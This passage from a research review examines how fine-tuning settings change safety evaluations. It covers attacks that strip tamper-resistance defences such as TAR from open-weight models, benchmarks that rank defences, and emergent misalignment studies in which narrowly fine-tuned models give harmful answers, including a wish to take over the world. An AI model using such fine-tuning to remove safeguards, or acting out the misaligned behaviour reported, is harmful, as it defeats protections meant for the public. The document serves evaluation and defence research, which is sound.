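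These figures are generous to TAR, because Qi and colleagues tried each test with and without the start marker and kept the better result.

The original paper measured how much capability this version of TAR removed with MMLU, where the loss is about ten points. MMLU is a multiple-choice test scored by which letter the model rates most likely, so a model can do fairly well on it without being able to write a sentence. GSM8K and HumanEval require the model to write out a solution, and v1 failed almost every time on both. The last two rows show that TAR also made the model more likely to fulfil harmful requests in general. TAR's extra training seems to have weakened the original refusals, as other fine-tuning does.

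### How TAR's makers responded

Tamirisa and colleagues revised their paper and accepted the main findings. They confirmed that robustness at 1,000 steps varies with the order of the data. They had missed this because their data-loading software replaced the seeds they chose with a default seed, so they tested the defence only on data orders already used in its training. When they fixed the fault, the variation appeared.

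The revised paper makes the narrower claim that, under nearly all of the 26 biosecurity adversaries, the protection holds consistently for 500 steps but becomes unpredictable beyond that. Its attacks last 500 steps by default, and each result is an average over three seeds. Average accuracy after an attack, across the 26 configurations, is 35.2%, up from 31.3% in the first version, while the rival methods in the same comparison end above 60%. So TAR does add resistance to these attacks, but these averages still don't show what the best attack achieves.

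They also argue that developers can repair weaknesses as they find them. One kind of attack, which trains on harmless text and then on hazardous text, had restored accuracy to 58.7%. After they added a short version of it to the simulated attacks, the full version reached only 29.7%, and the average over all 26 adversaries fell from 44.9% to 35.2%. The two adversaries of that kind account for only about 2 points of this roughly 10-point drop, so the repair helped against others too. The result doesn't show how TAR would do against an attack nobody has thought of yet, because its makers chose some of the test attacks for having broken earlier versions.

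Casper and colleagues (2025) observe a similar gap in the wider field, where defences claimed to resist thousands of steps resist only several hundred when outsiders test them. For TAR, the original figure was 5,000 steps and the revised figure is 500.

### What the defences may still be worth

Neither team had claimed to stop every attack. Both considered only fine-tuning, not other ways of changing the weights, such as pruning, which deletes some of them. Rosati and colleagues had reported that high learning rates break RepNoise, and Qi and colleagues mostly tested it at learning rates where it was supposed to work. Tamirisa and colleagues limited their adversary's computing budget and wrote that people can eventually get around tamper resistance.

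A defence that fails in the worst case may still increase the computation an attack needs. If an attack on TAR works with only one seed in five, an adversary needs five runs on average. That is still little computation compared with building the defence, which took 48,000 steps of simulated attacks (750 rounds of 64). An adversary also needs to succeed only once, and can then pass the altered weights on to others. Qi and colleagues suggest that such defences might be more useful against accidental damage by ordinary users, if their makers test and advertise them for that purpose.

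There is some evidence that test settings made TAR look more durable. Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned the defended model on economics texts at a tenth of the learning rate used in the biosecurity attacks. Its economics score rose by 5.0 points, but its accuracy on the biosecurity questions rose by only 2.0, to 30.1%. The low learning rate may partly explain the small biosecurity gain, because fine-tuning on the retain set restored the knowledge at the higher rate.

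### Training for longer

RepNoise and TAR both date from 2024. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) tested six other defences to see whether their protection lasts when the attacker keeps training. Vaccine, VAA and SAM-unlearning train a model to stay safe under small disturbances to its weights or internal activity. Booster simulates one harmful training step and penalises the progress that step makes. CTRAP and SDD try to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model's general abilities.

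The team applied each defence to four open models and attacked every defended model at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. They attacked the undefended models the same way. Each attack used LoRA and trained the model on 9,000 harmful examples three times over, which took 3,375 steps. At 21 points during each attack, a judge scored the model's answers to 1,000 harmful requests from 0 to 1 by how useful they were for the harmful purpose. The team also tracked the model's ability with 600 multiple-choice questions.

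All 72 models became more harmful during training, by an average of 0.372, but the increases ranged from 0.022 to 0.520. Comparing defended models with undefended ones is more informative. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the defences made practically no difference to final harmfulness. The six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one finished at 0.528.

Some attacks would have left the attacker with a less capable model. When the team attacked VAA on Qwen3 at the highest learning rate, harmfulness rose to 0.363 and then fell to 0.241, while ability dropped from 0.455 to 0.255, roughly the level of guessing. But on Llama-2 with Vaccine, harmfulness rose from 0.013 to 0.393 and ability improved. The clearest exception was VAA on Zephyr, another open model, where harmfulness never passed 0.069. The defended model had already lost much of its ability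 before the attack, scoring 0.425 against 0.664 for the undefended Zephyr, so some of its apparent safety may come from being less capable.

Zloczower and colleagues attribute the failures to the order in which the two sides act. The defender must choose a defence before releasing the weights, and prepares for disturbances of a certain size or attacks of a certain length. The attacker then decides how long to train. Experiments with TAR fit this account. Tamirisa and colleagues varied the length of the simulated attacks between 8 and 64 steps and found that longer simulations made the protection last longer, but it eventually failed in every case.

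It is less clear whether the length of the attack defeats these six defences. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, after about as much training as it took in the undefended model. Many of the defences therefore seem to have failed against an attack of fairly ordinary length. The results can't show how short a successful attack could be, because the learning rate was still warming up for the first 337 steps, and an attacker planning a shorter run would raise it sooner.

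The study also has some of the same limits as the tests it criticises. Each run used a single seed, and all runs used the same attack data. With 72 results in the same direction, chance can't explain the overall pattern, but small differences between defences mean little. The team built the defended models themselves, mostly with each defence's original code. They adapted SAM-unlearning from removing biological knowledge to refusing harmful requests, so a poor result for that method may partly reflect the adaptation.

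## Do rankings of models and defences survive a change of settings?

Changing the attack weakened every defence examined so far. That need not trouble someone choosing between two models, as long as the better one stays better. Let h(i, s) be the harmfulness of model i after fine-tuning under setting s, and split it into parts:

h(i, s) = aᵢ + bₛ + cᵢₛ

Here aᵢ is the model's own level, bₛ is what the setting does to all models alike, and cᵢₛ is what it does to this model in particular. The gap between models i and j is then:

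h(i, s) − h(j, s) = (aᵢ − aⱼ) + (cᵢₛ − cⱼₛ)

When models are compared under the same settings, any effect the settings have on all of them equally (bₛ) cancels. A learning rate that makes every model 20 points more harmful therefore doesn't change the ranking. But a learning rate that raises model i's harmfulness by 10 points more than model j's reverses their order if i was safer by less than 10 points. Checking a ranking therefore requires testing several models under several settings.

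Separate papers rarely have enough in common to show whether rankings survive a change of settings. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which studies models trained without hazardous text from the start, lists earlier papers by the longest fine-tuning attack in each, but some teams trained for much longer than their attacks needed. Shared benchmarks avoid this problem by running the same tests on every model, though their results differ on how much the settings matter.

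### A separate search for every model

In TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues test 21 open models against nine attacks. Six attacks train the model on harmful data, and two train it on harmless text from books. The ninth leaves the weights alone and alters the model's internal representation of the prompt. For each model and each of the eight training attacks, a search program tries 40 configurations, for a total of 6,720 runs. The search varies the learning rate by up to a factor of 1,000 and the training length from 16 to 1,024 steps, as well as the schedule, the prompt template and, where it applies, the LoRA rank.

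StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests with its own judge, scores each fine-tuned model from 0 to 1. Specific, convincing answers score higher, so the score is not simply the share of answers that are harmful. The team discards runs that reduced the model's MMLU-Pro accuracy by more than 10%, then reports the most harmful remaining run from each search.

Under its worst attack, every one of the 21 models scored above 0.74. Since the scale ends at 1, that leaves little room to rank them by their worst case. The average over the malicious attacks separates them better. The next table gives that average for base models and for the post-trained versions, which have had further training to act as assistants:

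| Model | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion weights | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3, 1 billion | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3, 3 billion | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 0.73 | 0.76 |

Post-training appears to help Qwen3 and hurt Llama 3 at every size. If the base and post-trained versions were equally likely to do better in each comparison, each family would favour the same version at every size only about 3% of the time. But models in a family share much of their training recipe, so the seven comparisons are closer to two independent observations.

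In two comparisons, differences in harmfulness seem to come mainly from the quality of the models' answers rather than how often they refuse. After the attacks, the base and post-trained 8-billion-parameter Llama models both refused 10% of requests, but the post-trained one wrote slightly better harmful answers. A second judge gave the smallest Qwen3 base model a harmfulness score of 0.76 and the largest 0.84. These two models refused about equally often (12% and 10%), and the small one was less harmful mainly because its answers were worse.

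An earlier version of the TamperBench paper offers an accidental test of the ranking. Its attacks used much less harmful data, for instance 64 examples for LoRA where the current version uses 1,350. The average scores of the four eight-billion-weight models changed as follows:

| Model | Earlier version | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 base | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3 post-trained | 0.74 | 0.69 |
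| Llama 3 post-trained | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3 base | 0.83 | 0.72 |

The models' order changed between families but not within them. Llama 3 base went from most resistant to third, and Qwen3 base from least resistant to second. The judge may explain some of this, because Qwen3 base still scores 0.84 with the current version's second judge. Hossain and colleagues had doubted whether the earlier differences were statistically significant.

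In the earlier version, the ranking of models also depended on whether the harm was deliberate. Llama 3 base did slightly better than post-trained Qwen3 against malicious attacks, but Qwen3 did better after benign fine-tuning, averaging 0.34 compared with 0.41 to 0.62 for the Llama 3 models. The benign figures also come from the most harmful run in each search. Ordinary users wouldn't choose settings that way, so the benign ranking reflects how badly an accident could go and may differ from the ranking for typical users.

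Using another safety test might also change the ranking. Across 48 pairings of model and attack, changes in StrongREJECT had a rank correlation of 0.54 with changes in Policy-Eval, the usage-policy scoring that Qi and colleagues introduced in 2023. If the scores are normally distributed, this means the two tests would put two results in the same order only about 69% of the time.

### What the utility constraint changes

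Without the 10% limit, the search picks the most harmful run regardless of how much accuracy the model loses. For Qwen3-8B, that run cut MMLU-Pro accuracy from 59% to 18%, not far above the 10% expected from guessing among ten options.

The exact limit also matters. Raising it from 10% to 20% increased harmfulness especially sharply for the Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion weights. A model's rank can therefore change with the researchers' choice of limit, even when the model and the attacks stay the same.

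Because of measurement error, some runs will pass or fail the limit by chance. The team uses 560 MMLU-Pro questions, which gives a standard error of about 2.1 points for a model that starts at 59%. The limit allows that model to lose 5.9 points. A model that starts at 18% can lose only 1.8 points, and its standard error is 1.6. The earlier version used 140 questions, which made the standard error for a typical Llama model about as large as the permitted loss.

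MMLU-Pro scores are a reasonable proxy for other abilities. When a model's MMLU-Pro score fell by 10% or more, its scores on tests of mathematics, conversation, coding and instruction following each also fell by 10% or more in 79% to 89% of cases.

### Tuning the defence as well as the attack

TamperBench includes five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, all released by the developers of the defences. After the malicious attacks, four of the five refused between 9% and 13% of harmful requests, close to the 10% refused by the undefended model. The fifth, TAR, refused 38%.

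One of those four, CRL, trains the model to group its representations of harmful prompts together. In the earlier version of the paper, it lowered average harmfulness by 0.25 but worst-case harmfulness by only 0.01, so its rank depended on the measure used. Against the current version's attacks, it lowers average harmfulness by 0.06.

These comparisons give the attacker 40 tries and the defender one. Hossain and colleagues also ran a 30-trial search over the settings of some defences. Under a weakened attack, Qwen3-8B scored 0.56 with the Booster defence at its default settings and 0.07 with tuned settings. That difference is larger than most gaps between models in the benchmark, so a ranking of defences at their defaults may largely reflect which ones have good defaults.

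The 0.07 doesn't show that Booster is durable, because the search tested every candidate against a single attack configuration, the one that had worked best on the undefended model. Once the tuned model was public, an attacker could search for a configuration that worked better against it. The search also selected only for low harmfulness after the attack, which a defence can achieve by ruining the model. Two other defences that the team built themselves, CTRL and T-Vaccine, cut Llama's MMLU-Pro accuracy from about 40% to about 8%.

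Sometimes the published settings did not work. For SDD, the team raised the learning rate to 40 times the original paper's value because they saw little effect at the lower one. For CTRL, they cut training from 50 epochs to 5 because longer training made the model forget too much. A ranking of these defences therefore applies only to the versions tested, and another team's version of the same method could rank differently.

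### One configuration for every model

Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, take the opposite approach and attack every model with the same main configuration. It uses full fine-tuning for 500 steps, with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 8. They apply it to eleven models with four sets of attack data, test each model every 100 steps, and summarise the run as the tamper resistance integral:

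TRI = ∫₀ᵀ Safety(t) · Capability(t) dt

Here t is the training step and T is the last step. Safety is the share of WMDP biosecurity questions that the model gets wrong, and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. The published scores run from 0.145 to 0.358, so they must have been divided by T, making them averages over the run. The score multiplies safety by capability at each step before averaging, so a model can't score well by being safe at one point and capable at another.

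The integral is higher when a model fails later, so a model that fails at step 400 scores higher than one that fails at step 50, even though the two may look identical at the end. But if tests are 100 steps apart, a failure at step 10 looks much like one at step 90.

A more serious problem is that eight of the eleven models have no added defence. Nobody removed their knowledge of biology, so "safety" mostly measures how little biology they knew. If such a model answers a share p of both the hazardous and the general questions correctly, its score is p(1 − p). The score is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but 0.16 at p = 0.8, so the more knowledgeable model looks less resistant to tampering.

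Dahlgren and Muhamed report that the scores remain stable across attack configurations, and suggest that the scores capture intrinsic properties of the models. In one appendix check, the leading models stay ahead with all four sets of attack data, which is useful evidence. The other check halves the batch size, but only for Llama 3.1 8B, whose score falls from 0.314 to 0.292.

They consider that change small, and it is small compared with the distance from first place to last. But it is larger than several gaps between neighbours:

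| Place | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Llama 3 8B with the LAT defence | 0.321 |
| 4 | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.320 |
| 5 | Llama 3.1 8B, no defence | 0.316 |
| 6 | Llama 3 8B with the RR defence | 0.297 |

With a score of 0.292, Llama 3.1 8B would fall below the model with RR, and the defence would appear to help instead of hurt. The RR model's score might also have changed, but the team didn't test it at the smaller batch size. By the formula at the start of this section, a result for one model isn't enough to show whether a ranking is stable. Neither check varies the learning rate, training length or seed, or replaces full fine-tuning with LoRA.

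Each test has only 100 questions, which further limits the ranking. A model with a safety of 0.50 and a capability of 0.63 has a score of 0.315, the product of the two. The standard errors are about 0.05 for safety and 0.028 for capability, which give the score a standard error of about 0.034. Averaging over the run barely reduces this error, because the questions stay the same. By Wang's rule of thumb for models tested on the same questions, two scores must differ by about 0.07 to be significantly different. The top six models are within 0.061 of one another, so these data can't rank them, even before allowing for differences between training runs.

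### How TAR does well in one benchmark and comes last in the other

TAR, the defence trained against simulated attacks, ranks last of the eleven models in TamperTest, scoring 0.145 in the paper's table and 0.161 in its text, both below the tenth model's 0.194. But in TamperBench it is the most effective of the five defences, measured by refusals after an attack. Its average harmfulness is 0.41, against 0.76 for the undefended model. In the earlier version of the TamperBench paper, TAR also lowers worst-case harmfulness by 0.21, but in the current version its worst case is above 0.74, like every other model's.

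| | TamperBench | TamperTest |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard | Refusing harmful requests | Lacking biosecurity knowledge |
| Attack settings | Most harmful of 40 permitted trials | One main configuration |
| Ability lost through the defence | Reported separately | Lowers the score |
| Ability lost through the attack | Rules out the run if above 10% | Lowers the score |

The benchmarks test different safeguards, and perhaps different checkpoints, but how they treat lost ability is enough to explain the contrast. Hossain and colleagues found that TAR scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, while the other released defences scored 40% or more. TamperBench discards an attack if it lowers accuracy by more than 10% of the defended model's own starting score, so TAR isn't penalised for ability lost before the attack. The low starting score may even help TAR, because an attack can remove only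 1.8 more points before the benchmark discards it.

In TamperTest the same damage is decisive. Dahlgren and Muhamed report an average safety of 0.917 for TAR and an average capability of 0.144. They also allow for a weighted score, Safetyᵖ · Capabilityᑫ, so that users can decide how much each part matters. Compare TAR with the example model above, at 0.50 and 0.63, and set p = 1. TAR comes out ahead if:

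0.917 × 0.144ᑫ > 0.50 × 0.63ᑫ

TAR wins when q, the weight on capability relative to safety, is below about 0.41, but it loses badly when the two are weighted equally. No further experiment can settle which weight is right. A developer who wants people to use the model needs a high q, while someone concerned only with keeping hazardous knowledge from an attacker might accept a low one.

TAR's low capability in TamperTest may also depend on how the benchmark scores answers. TAR got 91.7% of the biosecurity questions wrong, whereas random guessing among four options would get about 75% wrong, so it probably often failed to give its answer in the required form. Hossain and colleagues observed this problem on MMLU-Pro, where TAR gave no letter in 22% of its responses and its accuracy rose from 18% to 24% when a language model graded the answers instead.

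Qi and colleagues had scored the same checkpoint, TAR v2, by the answer letter to which it assigned the highest probability. By that method it reached 55.0% on MMLU and 28.1% on the biosecurity questions, which would give a starting score of 0.72 × 0.55, or about 0.40. That is higher than the winning average in TamperTest, though it leaves out the attack and two of the three general tests. TAR v2 is damaged, but its rank depends on whether the test requires it to generate text.

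### A stable order across learning rates

*SPQR* (Alam, Saadi and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct claim that a ranking survives a change of hyperparameters. The benchmark covers text-to-image diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion. It tests how well defences against generating nudity, violence and other unwanted content still work after benign fine-tuning.

The team varied the learning rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ for a selection of defences. Robustness fell as the rate rose, but the defences' ranking stayed the same. UCE hardly changed while other defences declined, so the size of the gaps between defences did depend on the learning rate. The team describes its main setting as mid-range, but the listed rate is 10⁻⁴, the highest it tried. The check therefore covers lower learning rates than the main experiments used, but no higher ones.

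The order changed much more when the team varied which weights to train. These are the robustness scores of six of the eleven defences, where higher is better:

| Defence | Full fine-tuning | Cross-attention layers only | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| RECE | 0.980 | 0.942 | 0.980 |
| UCE | 0.942 | 0.786 | 0.819 |
| SalUn | 0.726 | 0.869 | 1.000 |
| Scissorhands | 0.477 | 0.712 | 0.960 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.159 | 0.120 | 0.087 |
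| FMN | 0.149 | 0.113 | 0.146 |

From full fine-tuning to LoRA, UCE falls from second to seventh among the eleven defences, and Scissorhands rises from eighth to third. Excluding ties, 15 of the 53 pairs of defences swap order. AdvUnlearn and FMN are always at the bottom, which makes the ranking look more stable than it is. Among the other nine defences, 14 of 34 pairs swap, not far from the half expected if the two rankings were unrelated. The three kinds of training also differ in length, from 1–3 epochs for LoRA to 10–20 for full fine-tuning, so either the kind of training or its length could explain the changes in rank.

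The size of these gaps is hard to interpret. Alam and colleagues define robustness as 1/(1 + e^Δ), where Δ is the rise in the percentage of harmful images. A model whose percentage doesn't change should then score 0.5, and RECE's 0.980 would mean that fine-tuning made it safer by almost four percentage points. By this formula, only about six points separate the best defence from the worst under full fine-tuning, which doesn't fit the severe failures the paper describes. The order is still meaningful if the formula actually used also falls as harm rises, but some of the swaps could be noise, especially as the listed settings include only one seed.

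### When an order can be expected to hold

SPQR's results give a rough idea of how far apart two defences must score for their order to survive a change of settings. Switching from full fine-tuning to LoRA raised robustness by 0.13 on average. This is bₛ, the part common to all defences, so it doesn't affect their ranking. The changes for individual defences had a standard deviation of 0.23, which includes both cᵢₛ and chance. The difference between two defences' changes has a standard deviation of about 0.33. If the changes are roughly normal and unrelated to the starting scores, two defences that start 0.33 apart keep their order about 84% of the time, and two that start 0.10 apart do so only about 62% of the time.

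The figures apply to image models and to one kind of change, but the same calculation would work for any benchmark that reports several models under several settings. A ranking is most likely to hold when the gap is wide and the new settings differ only in degree, such as a slightly lower learning rate. It is less likely to hold when the training data change or LoRA replaces full fine-tuning. The Llama-2 experiments showed the same contrast between changing the learning rate and changing the training method.

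TamperBench searches for the worst configuration of each model, so its ranking doesn't depend on one arbitrary choice of settings. The ranking still depends on the range of the search, the utility constraint and the test data, and the best of 40 trials is a biased estimate. A buyer or regulator would do better to treat models that are close together in any of these rankings as tied.

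## Are tests for emergent misalignment, unlearning and worst-case misuse affected too?

Every experiment so far has measured how much of a safeguard survives further training. Researchers also fine-tune models to find out whether learning bad behavior in one area makes a model behave badly in others, whether deleted knowledge comes back, and how dangerous a model could become if an attacker fine-tuned it. Each of these tests can make a model look safer than it is if the training is too weak, and training that is too heavy causes different errors.

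### Misbehaviour that spreads

In February 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that they had fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, including some that expressed a wish to take over the world. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, meaning that training a model on a narrow bad task makes it misbehave in many other areas.

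The measured rate of emergent misalignment depends heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) report in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the original rate was 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked for their interesting results, but only 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o, the rate on the eight questions was 7.5%, compared with 0.2% for a version trained on secure code, so the effect is real but was less than half as large as in the original experiment.

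They then trained 12 open models with LoRA on 5,400 code examples, which took 43 steps. Each model had an insecure version and a secure version, and nearly all had both under two seeds. A judge scored 720 sentence completions per version from 0 to 10. The next table shows how many points lower the insecure version scored, with an asterisk where the difference was significant at the 5% level:

| Model | First seed | Second seed |
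|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 | 1.00* |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 0.33 | −0.37* |

The other six models showed no significant difference. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that emergent misalignment is far from universal, because only two of the 12 models had it under both seeds and three more had it under only one.

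Counting significant results exaggerates how much the seeds disagree. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base had a larger difference under its first seed than Qwen3-235B, but its scores were too noisy for the difference to be significant. Its p-values imply standard errors of about 1.1 and 0.9 points, so the results from its two seeds are less than one standard error apart, and their average of 1.8 points would be significant. Llama-3.1-70B missed the 5% significance threshold under its first seed with p = 0.051. For these two models, at least, the mixed result may come from testing too few answers.

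### How long and how fast to train

The same model can pass or fail depending on when training stops. Schreiber and Goldstein tested checkpoints during training and looked for the last one at which the insecure version was not significantly worse than the secure one. At that checkpoint, the models had learned 93% of the insecure-coding task on average. DeepSeek-V3.1 reached it at step 8 of 40. A researcher who stopped there would have called the model robust, although it ended up the most misaligned of the 12.

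OpenAI's service did not provide checkpoints for GPT-4o, so Schreiber and Goldstein lowered the learning rate to 3% of the default instead. The gap between the insecure and secure versions shrank from 2.38 points to 0.56, while the model kept 97.7% of its performance on the coding task. They see emergent misalignment as a result of overtraining that careful developers can avoid.

Their evidence is weaker for the noisier models, because they call a checkpoint safe whenever the difference is not significant. With a standard error of 0.9, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base could score about 1.7 points worse and still pass. Its last safe checkpoint came at step 36, so the misalignment may have built up gradually and only become detectable near the end. DeepSeek-V3.1 is a better example of a sudden change, since under its first seed the difference stayed near zero until step 8 and then rose sharply.

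Some settings matter less. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-32B, trained on risky financial advice, generally became more misaligned as its training loss fell, and that changing the learning schedule made little difference. Learning rate and training length may therefore affect misalignment mainly by changing how far the loss falls. The GPT-4o result is compatible with this, because performance on a task can level off while the loss keeps falling.

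### Robust model or weak configuration?

When a replication fails, the model may be robust or the training may have been too weak to produce the effect. Schreiber and Goldstein have some evidence that weak training is the explanation. They also trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, and all 12 became significantly misaligned. The comparison is imperfect because their test covers harm and human safety, which overlap with bad medical advice, so some of the effect may reflect the narrow task itself.

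Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, deal with that overlap by removing test questions from the same field as the training data. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets, with one configuration and one seed, and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy. If r is the rate of a behaviour, its score is:

Δ = (r_after − r_before) / (1 − r_before)

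A score of 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible rate. The average score across behaviours and datasets ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B.

Llama-3.3-70B came second with 0.306, although Schreiber and Goldstein had found no emergent misalignment in the same model under either seed. The training data probably explain much of the difference. In the newer study, the misalignment rate on Betley and colleagues' eight questions, averaged over all eight models, was 0.00 after training on insecure code but 0.18 after training on incorrect financial advice. A team that tried only insecure code on models of this size could easily conclude that they resist emergent misalignment.

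The near-zero result for Qwen3.8-27B is harder to interpret. Only 16 of its 64 layers use full attention, the standard mechanism for passing information between tokens. LoRA changed the attention in those 16 layers but not the mechanism that replaces it in the other 48. Domingues and colleagues suggest this may explain the result.

Some evidence also suggests that the model really is robust. The training converged, and LoRA did change another component in all 64 layers. In other models, training a very small part of the network can be enough to cause emergent misalignment. Turner and colleagues (2025) produced it with a single rank-1 adapter, the smallest addition LoRA allows. Full fine-tuning of Qwen3.8-27B would help to separate the two explanations. Until someone tries it, the score of 0.001 describes the model under only one LoRA set-up.

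Checking whether a model learned the narrow task would also help, since a model that never learned to write insecure code can't be used to test whether learning it causes broader misalignment. But passing this check isn't enough to call a model robust, because DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned between 93% and 100% of the task at step 8, before its misalignment appeared.

Training that is too heavy can make a model look more misaligned than it is. Ministral-3-14B lost 6.7 points of general ability, and its share of coherent answers fell by 23 points. Domingues and colleagues exclude incoherent answers, but a weakened model can still state more falsehoods in coherent ones, and these count as hallucination. The researchers acknowledge that part of Ministral's top score may reflect lost ability.

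### Comparing ranks and model sizes

The rank-1 result does not show that LoRA rank is unimportant. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reproduced emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B at ranks 1 and 32, but changed too many other settings to isolate the effect of rank. LoRA normally multiplies its added matrices by α/r, where r is the rank and α is a constant the experimenter chooses. The rank-1 runs used α = 256 and the rank-32 runs used α = 64, so the multipliers were 256 and 2. The rank-1 runs also had twice the learning rate, and the rank-32 runs trained more parts of the network.

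Studies that look similar can also differ in one important setting. Domingues and colleagues used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) used 10⁻⁴, though both trained for one epoch with one seed, at rank 32 and α = 64. This tenfold difference is far larger than the 2.5-fold change that roughly doubled Llama-2's harmfulness rate on Alpaca.

Settings often change with model size too. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) trained its emergent misalignment models for two epochs if they had 7 to 20 billion weights and for seven if they had 70 billion, and adjusted the learning rate to keep training stable. It used five seeds for the smaller models and one for the larger. These choices are sensible for building working models, but they make it hard to isolate the effect of size.

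Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models became more misaligned, with a correlation of 0.67 across 13 models. They chose a learning rate for each model, so size may not be the only cause. They also say the correlation depends on models above 200 billion weights. Domingues and colleagues saw no clear link with size, but their largest model had 70 billion weights, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

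### When longer answers look like resistance

Rao and colleagues also tested whether emergent misalignment is easy to reverse. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe financial advice, then on the risky advice again. At intervals during training, they asked the model each of the eight questions from Betley and colleagues 50 times.

In the initial results, about 40 safe examples removed most of the misalignment, and the model stayed aligned when researchers tried to misalign it again. This suggested that a few safe examples could have a lasting effect.

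Then they noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the second round of risky advice misaligned the model again. The difference in length had made the model look resistant to further bad training. The researchers don't establish why length mattered, but longer answers contain more tokens to learn from and may also teach a style that carries over to the test questions.

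The choice of test could also have misled the researchers. They also tried StrongREJECT, the set of harmful requests used in TamperBench, and saw no strong sign of misalignment. Emergent misalignment shows up mainly as harmful answers to innocent questions, so a test of refusals can miss it.

### Is the knowledge gone?

Researchers test unlearning methods such as TAR by training the model further to see whether the removed knowledge returns. If it returns quickly, the method probably only hid it. If it doesn't, this training may have been too short or badly tuned.

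*Deep Ignorance* tests an alternative, keeping the knowledge out from the start. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens of text. A keyword filter flagged documents with at least two terms linked to biological threats. In the strictest version, they removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training text. In another version, they used a small classifier to keep harmless flagged documents in the final stage of training.

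They measured what the models knew with the biosecurity questions from WMDP. They found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so they dropped 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. On the remaining 868, the unfiltered model scored 43.2% and the strictly filtered one 34.7%. Random guessing would score 25%.

The attack trained each model for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of scientific text related to biological threats. The filtered models resisted the attack more than ten times as long as models protected by circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a trained model's internal processing of hazardous text. No defence worked when the attack also put a passage containing the answer in the prompt.

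The training text in a long attack can also teach the subject to a model that never knew it, so a higher score may reflect new learning instead of recovered knowledge. Like Qi and colleagues in their work on TAR, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues partly separate the two by also fine-tuning on harmless text, in this case Wikipedia articles. The models with circuit breaking quickly regained their biosecurity knowledge, while the filtered models' scores did not change.

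The main attack may have been weaker than its number of steps suggests. The team ran full fine-tuning twice and LoRA twice, all at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. This rate is low for LoRA by Thinking Machines' rule of thumb, yet the published curves average all four runs. In a related experiment, the team found that a learning-rate warm-up made attacks slightly more effective. The filtered models' advantage over circuit breaking is probably real, since both faced the same attack, but the best attack may need fewer steps than the averaged curves suggest.

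### What counts as a long attack?

The paper also compares its attack with those in ten earlier papers, which ran for anywhere from 8 to 3,000 steps. Hu and colleagues (2024) are at the short end and Łucki and colleagues (2024) at the long end. Steps alone are a poor measure, though, because batch sizes ranged from 1 to 128. Multiplying the two gives the number of examples processed:

| Attack | Most steps | Largest batch | Examples processed, at most |
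|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 8 | 4 | 32 |
| Łucki and colleagues | 3,000 | 1 | 3,000 |
| Tamirisa and colleagues | 500 | 128 | 64,000 |
| Qi and colleagues (2024) | 1,000 | 64 | 64,000 |
| Attack on the filtered models | 10,000 | 16 | 160,000 |

The last column is an upper limit, because the most steps and the largest batch may come from different experiments. Łucki and colleagues trained for six times as many steps as Tamirisa and colleagues, but processed less than a twentieth as many examples if Tamirisa and colleagues always used their largest batch. The new attack used 20 times as many steps as Tamirisa and colleagues did, but may have processed only 2.5 times as many examples. The figures for Tamirisa and colleagues match the revised version of their paper.

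These differences matter most when an attack fails. If eight steps bring the knowledge back, the safeguard is fragile, and a longer test would add little. But a safeguard that withstands eight steps could still fail at step 50, so two papers that both report "no recovery" may have shown very different degrees of robustness.

### Looking for the worst case

A developer about to release a model's weights may want to know how much harm an attacker could do with them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested this at OpenAI before the company released its open model gpt-oss. They trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, a procedure they call malicious fine-tuning.

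Weak training is especially misleading in this kind of test. Let C(s) be the dangerous capability that a model reaches under configuration s. Measurement error aside, a team that tries the configurations in a set S finds:

max C(s) over s in S ≤ max C(s) over all possible s

A test for worst-case misuse gives a lower bound on the worst case. If the result crosses a danger threshold, the developer has a clear warning. Developers base decisions to release on results below the threshold, but some untried configuration may still cross it.

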